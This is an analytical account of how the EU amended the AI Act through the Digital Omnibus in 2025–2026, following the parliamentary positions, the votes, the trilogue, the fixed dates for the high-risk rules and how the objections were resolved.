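Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat, criticised letting companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. In part this was a complaint about the 2024 Act, which already allowed it for Annex III systems. But dropping the registration duty, as the Commission wanted, would have made it harder for outsiders to see which companies had used the exemption.

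The bill was also likely to gain new provisions. In January, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, were producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. McNamara wanted to explore whether the AI Act should ban such uses, and Virkkunen told the plenary on 20 January that the Commission would consider whether the Act needed explicit prohibitions. A ban might well have broad support, but MEPs and governments would still have to agree on how to define the banned uses.

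Putting the delay in a separate bill would have changed the bargaining as well as the timetable. While the delay was in the same text as the other amendments, anyone who needed it by August had a reason to give way on the rest. Critics of those amendments therefore stood to gain from a split at the Commission's expense, which may be why the Commission kept the separate bill in reserve. But MEPs who could accept the August date could also use the combined text to demand concessions for their votes.

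### The support for a delay, and the complaint that it did too little

The EPP presented the package as industrial policy. The EPP Group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025) called it a "critical boost" that would help Europe innovate and produce in a global market under pressure. In IMCO on 3 December, the group welcomed what it saw as clearer and more workable obligations. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had made a similar case in Berlin, saying that the Act "now comes with too many uncertainties" that were slowing European companies while the United States and China led the field.

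A company that builds its testing and documentation before the standards exist may have to redo the work when they arrive. Virkkunen argued in the plenary that very big global companies can cope with administrative burdens and smaller ones cannot. If she was right, starting the rules in August 2026 would have favoured the large American firms that critics accused her of helping. But the delay applied to companies of every size, so the large firms would gain the extra time too.

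Renew's support was conditional. Before the proposal came out, the group had asked the Commission in a letter not to weaken the monitoring of the riskiest AI systems, and Joveva credited the letter with getting the most controversial changes removed from the package. Renew could accept a delay that left the requirements unchanged more easily than a rewrite of them.

McNamara's position shows where the limit might lie. During 2025, when the code of practice for general-purpose models was late, he told a conference that "a delay is acceptable" but that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needed. He was talking about different rules, but the same reasoning applies to the high-risk ones. That view is also consistent with his attack on the lobbying in January, because he could think companies needed more time and still object to how the Commission came to propose a delay.

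Once the other groups had named their shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who negotiate for them on a bill, a majority favoured delaying the high-risk rules, according to Visser's *AI Omnibus*. The disagreement in the committees was therefore mostly about the form of the delay and the other amendments that came with it.

The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP, thought the Commission had been too timid. In IMCO on 3 December they called for deeper simplification and opposed an EU-level reporting mechanism, which was part of the other omnibus bill. In March they voted for the committees' text but still said, in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, that it fell short of what Europe needed to compete in AI.

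The ECR wanted lighter rules, so a delay that left the requirements in place would not have met this complaint. It also would not have met CCIA's request for the EU to raise the computing threshold used to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", because that threshold is unrelated to the high-risk dates.

Virkkunen's closing speech on 25 November was the nearest thing to a Commission reply. She described the package as a "first set of urgent measures" and said that a "fitness check" of all the EU's digital laws had begun the week before. Her remarks gave the ECR some hope of further cuts, but they also suggested to S&D members, who had just objected to reopening recent laws, that the Commission might soon reopen more of them.

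### The working group meeting of 4 February

The working group discussed the proposal on 4 February 2026, nine days after the LIBE hearing. The group's co-chair, McNamara, was by then also responsible for the bill. According to the European Parliament's page for the group, the meeting had two parts. In the first, experts drafting a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content reported their progress. The code is meant to help companies comply with Article 50 of the Act, which requires them to make deepfakes and other AI-generated material identifiable.

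That subject was connected to the omnibus because the Commission had proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark the systems' output. Here too, companies were waiting for a document explaining how to comply, and the legal duty was due to start in August.

In the second part, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, outlined the Digital Omnibus on AI and then exchanged views with the members. The page does not list their questions or her answers. Sippel, Voss and López Aguilar had made their remarks in LIBE, not in the working group. The group reported back to committee on 25 February, and Parliament links to a recording. IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint position on the bill on 18 March.

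## From the committees' report to the amended law, January 2026 onwards

Both MEPs who led Parliament's work on the bill sat in the working group. Michael McNamara continued to co-chair it after becoming LIBE's rapporteur, and Arba Kokalari, IMCO's rapporteur, was a member, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Kokalari wrote on LinkedIn that she would tackle the "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules" that hinder the development and use of AI. McNamara, by contrast, had said that he would not let urgency replace evidence and accountability.

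They worked quickly. According to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, they were formally appointed on 21 January 2026. Their draft report came out 15 days later, and the committees voted on the final version eight weeks after the appointment.

### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

The draft contained only what the two rapporteurs, Kokalari and McNamara, could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. They agreed that the high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. These fixed dates replaced the trigger, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*, reported on 5 February that this would remove the Commission's discretion to start the rules early.

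The rapporteurs accepted the Commission's reasons for a delay almost in full. In the explanatory statement, which PPC Land quotes, they called a postponement necessary because of late standards and "delayed guidelines, governance and conformity assessment frameworks". They objected only to the method, and wanted set dates for legal certainty and predictability. They also wanted the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to avoid a further delay, according to European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*.

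The two dates were the Commission's own backstop dates, so Kokalari and McNamara gained certainty by giving up any chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had used the trigger in February 2027, the Annex III rules would have applied from August 2027. With the fixed date, people who apply for jobs or loans wait four months longer for the Act's protection, even if the standards are ready. But providers could plan for a single date from the day the law passed, and nobody could postpone the rules by slowing work on the standards.

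Any fixed date would have provided certainty, even one earlier than these. According to the European Outdoor Group's summary of the amendments, the earliest date MEPs proposed for Annex III systems was 1 December 2026, a delay of only four months. The summary also lists an amendment that would have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards. Employers' duty to tell staff before using a high-risk system on them, for example, does not depend on a standard, so it could have started in August 2026 as planned.

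Two amendments instead proposed 2 August 2028 for both kinds of system, which would have delayed the Annex III rules by two years. One copied a text that FESI, the sporting goods industry's federation, had drafted and sent to MEPs, as FESI itself pointed out. In January McNamara had accused the Commission of similarly copying large technology companies' proposals. The committees did not adopt the later date for the Annex III rules.

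Some organisations wanted to keep the rules' start date linked to the standards. Niestadt lists SMEunited, which represents small firms, and two telecoms associations that asked for the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, also supported a link in an opinion it adopted on the day of the committees' vote. CCIA, the lobby group for large technology companies, asked for the same two fixed dates as the rapporteurs.

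A fixed date protects companies from the rules applying unexpectedly early, but it is no better than the trigger at protecting them from having to comply without standards. That risk is probably worse for small firms, which have fewer people to interpret the requirements on their own.

### The votes in March

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The rapporteurs still emphasised different priorities in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Kokalari wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" and less overlap with product law. McNamara welcomed a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept and a new ban on "nudifier" systems, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

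The negotiators had little trouble with the dates in the final week. Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* describes a compromise text of 11 March that kept them. The negotiators had been arguing over when developers of lower-risk systems could use sensitive personal data to look for bias.

The committees rejected an ECR amendment that would have made the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. Piotr Müller, the ECR's negotiator in IMCO, said that "those who speak most loudly about transparency" should apply it in practice, according to the ECR Group. In January, Juan Fernando López Aguilar had asked how the Commission arrived at the omnibus. The amendment would not have answered that question, but it was a modest response to the same worry about lobbying, from a group that otherwise wanted lighter rules.

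The full Parliament approved the negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, MEPs also wanted lighter AI Act obligations for products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. This idea later caused far more difficulty than the dates for delaying the high-risk rules.

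### How much the working group contributed

The Council had adopted the same fixed dates on 13 March, five days before the committees voted. Niestadt (2026) wrote in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the committees' report "aligns with the Council's proposal" on this point. Parliament and the Council were both concerned that the trigger would leave companies unsure when the rules would start, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

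It is less clear whether the Council or the rapporteurs wrote the dates down first. The European Outdoor Group mentions Council wording of 23 January with fixed deadlines, which would put the Council almost two weeks ahead of the rapporteurs. However, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that several governments, in comments of 11 February on the Council's first compromise text, still objected to the Commission's power to start the rules early. Later that month, Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" in its comments on the second compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026). Perhaps the January text fixed the dates but still let the Commission bring them forward.

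Governments had complained about the trigger since early December and did not need MEPs to persuade them. The Council would probably have insisted on fixed dates even if Parliament had wanted to keep the trigger, so the working group cannot take sole credit for the change.

The timing inside Parliament also makes a large role for the group less likely. Its only dated session on the omnibus was with AI Office director Lucilla Sioli on 4 February. Bertuzzi reported on the rapporteurs' finished draft the next morning, so Sioli's answers are very unlikely to have shaped it. The group's meetings with the AI Office in autumn 2025 may have mattered more, since the missing standards came up there and both future rapporteurs could attend. But Sergey Lagodinsky argued against an unpredictable start date in the plenary in November, where every MEP could hear him.

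The working group more plausibly influenced the rules on marking AI-generated content. In its March position, the Council kept the Commission's six-month grace period for systems already on the market. Parliament shortened it to three months, ending on 2 November 2026. The European Outdoor Group does not list this among the changes in the rapporteurs' draft, so MEPs probably added it later, after the working group heard on 4 February from the experts writing the code of practice on marking. No public record connects that meeting to the change, but the timing fits, and MEPs did not take the shorter period from the Council.

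### The failed talks in April and the final law

Parliament and the Council had chosen the same dates, so their negotiators had little to settle about the delay itself. But the April trilogue ended without a deal after twelve hours because they disagreed about how far the AI Act should apply to products with their own safety laws. On 12 March several business organisations had called for AI in such products to be covered only by those laws, and many in the EPP were sympathetic.

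The Greens/EFA group published an angry account of the meeting, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*. Kim van Sparrentak, the group's negotiator for IMCO, called it "a German EPP coup together with the far right". The group also accused Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of proposing a two-week break instead of acting as an honest broker. The Greens were a party to the quarrel, so they are not a reliable source on who was to blame. Their account is more useful for understanding what the dispute was about, because they objected to exemptions for companies but not to the new dates. Van Sparrentak worried that the talks would fail altogether and leave companies in a "total legal vacuum" in August.

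Because the delay and the other amendments were in one bill, dates that Parliament and the Council had both accepted by the end of March depended for another six weeks on an argument about products such as machinery. In February the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE had urged them, in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), to ask the Commission to split the bill, so that the postponement could pass quickly and there would be more time for structural reform. The Commission had considered a separate bill in December but never proposed one.

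In the early hours of 7 May, the negotiators reached a deal under which the AI Act would no longer apply directly to products covered by the EU's machinery regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commission could instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation. For other products, such as lifts and toys, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties if the product law offers equivalent protection. Recital 5 of the amending law provides for delegated acts, so Parliament or the Council can block such a decision, whereas they could not have blocked the Commission's trigger.

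The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people or property. A system that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably fall outside the definition, but one that stops the doors closing on a passenger would still be covered. Some manufacturers' systems may therefore never face the high-risk rules, even after the delay ends.

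IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. There were 146 fewer votes in favour than in March.

The dates had not changed, so they do not explain the drop. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Müller had announced that the ECR would abstain because the law did not simplify enough. The ECR is too small to account for all 174 abstentions. The Patriots for Europe, a group further to the right, tried to have the agreement rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. Even Renew, McNamara's group, thought the simplification did not go far enough.

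The Council adopted the law on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its formal date as 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawyers and companies had feared that the high-risk rules might start to apply before the delay became law, but it entered into force six days before their start date under the old timetable.

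### What became of the objections

MEPs got more of what they wanted on the details of the law than on the way the Commission had prepared it.

| Objection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies could not plan around the trigger | Fixed dates replaced it | Answered |
| The delay might come after 2 August 2026 | The law entered into force on 27 July | Answered |
| Outsiders could not see which providers had exempted their own Annex III systems | Providers must still register, but with less information | Mostly answered |
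| Companies decide for themselves whether an Annex III system poses a significant risk | They still do | Dropped |
| Developers could use sensitive data too freely to correct bias | More of them may use it, but only where strictly necessary | Partly answered |
| The Commission reopened the Act without an impact assessment | The Commission never carried one out | Dropped |
| Technology companies had too much influence | The committees rejected the amendment on record-keeping | Dropped |
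| The package did too little for competitiveness | Machinery makers got an exemption, but most requirements stayed | Partly answered |

The complaint that the proposal lacked an impact assessment is the clearest example of a sound objection that had no effect. Niestadt's briefing points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever there are alternative policies to choose from. The Commission had said it saw no options worth comparing, but Parliament and the Council then both chose a different one. By then there was not enough time for a full assessment before August. MEPs could have refused to proceed without one, but that would have put at risk the delay to the high-risk rules, which most of them supported.

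The ban on nudifier systems probably made the bill easier to accept, though it addressed none of the objections to the delay. The Greens and the Left welcomed it while complaining that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The negotiators chose the same date for generative AI systems already on the market to start marking their output, one month later than Parliament had wanted and two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

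### The standards in autumn 2026, and verdicts on the delay

No harmonised standard for high-risk systems was ready on 2 August 2026, when the Annex III rules were originally due to start. The first came out in October and covers quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The others were still in development.

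Without the new law, providers would have had to meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight with no finished standards to follow, which supports the case for some delay.

The slow progress also suggests that giving up the trigger may have done the public little harm. The Commission could have brought the Annex III rules forward only by declaring the support adequate before 2 June 2027. With one standard finished in October 2026, it would have needed several more in quick succession or had to rely mainly on its own guidelines. It had kept the second option open, so an earlier start was possible, but that looks less likely than it did when CEN and CENELEC were promising the standards for the end of 2026.

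Little time remains to publish the other standards. Public consultation on the quality management standard closed in January 2026, and the standard was published about nine months later. If another standard took as long, its consultation would have to close by February 2027 for publication before December. Skipping the final vote on the most delayed drafts could save some time, but companies may still get the last standards only shortly before the rules apply, or after.

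Banks were among those pleased with the extra time, because they use AI to score borrowers and so often have Annex III systems. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, noted that from August banks would still have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The Commission had estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The range is wide because so little was known about the cost of compliance, and the estimate does not include any harm to people whom a faulty system treats unfairly in the meantime.

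Critics of the Act itself were less satisfied. In September, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus was "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained more time. In her view, the Act overregulates and its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a later date does not change that. "Cosmetic" is a fair description of the change for most Annex III systems, whose providers will face largely the same requirements 16 months later, but it is much less accurate for machinery makers, who no longer fall directly under the Act.

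The Greens and the Left, by contrast, thought there had been no need to reopen the Act. That is hard to accept if it means the old timetable posed no problems, given the state of the standards in August. Their argument about the length of the delay is stronger. The Commission, Parliament and the Council never showed why hiring and credit systems needed 16 more months. A shorter fixed delay, or postponing only the duties that depend on standards, would also have given companies a date to plan for.
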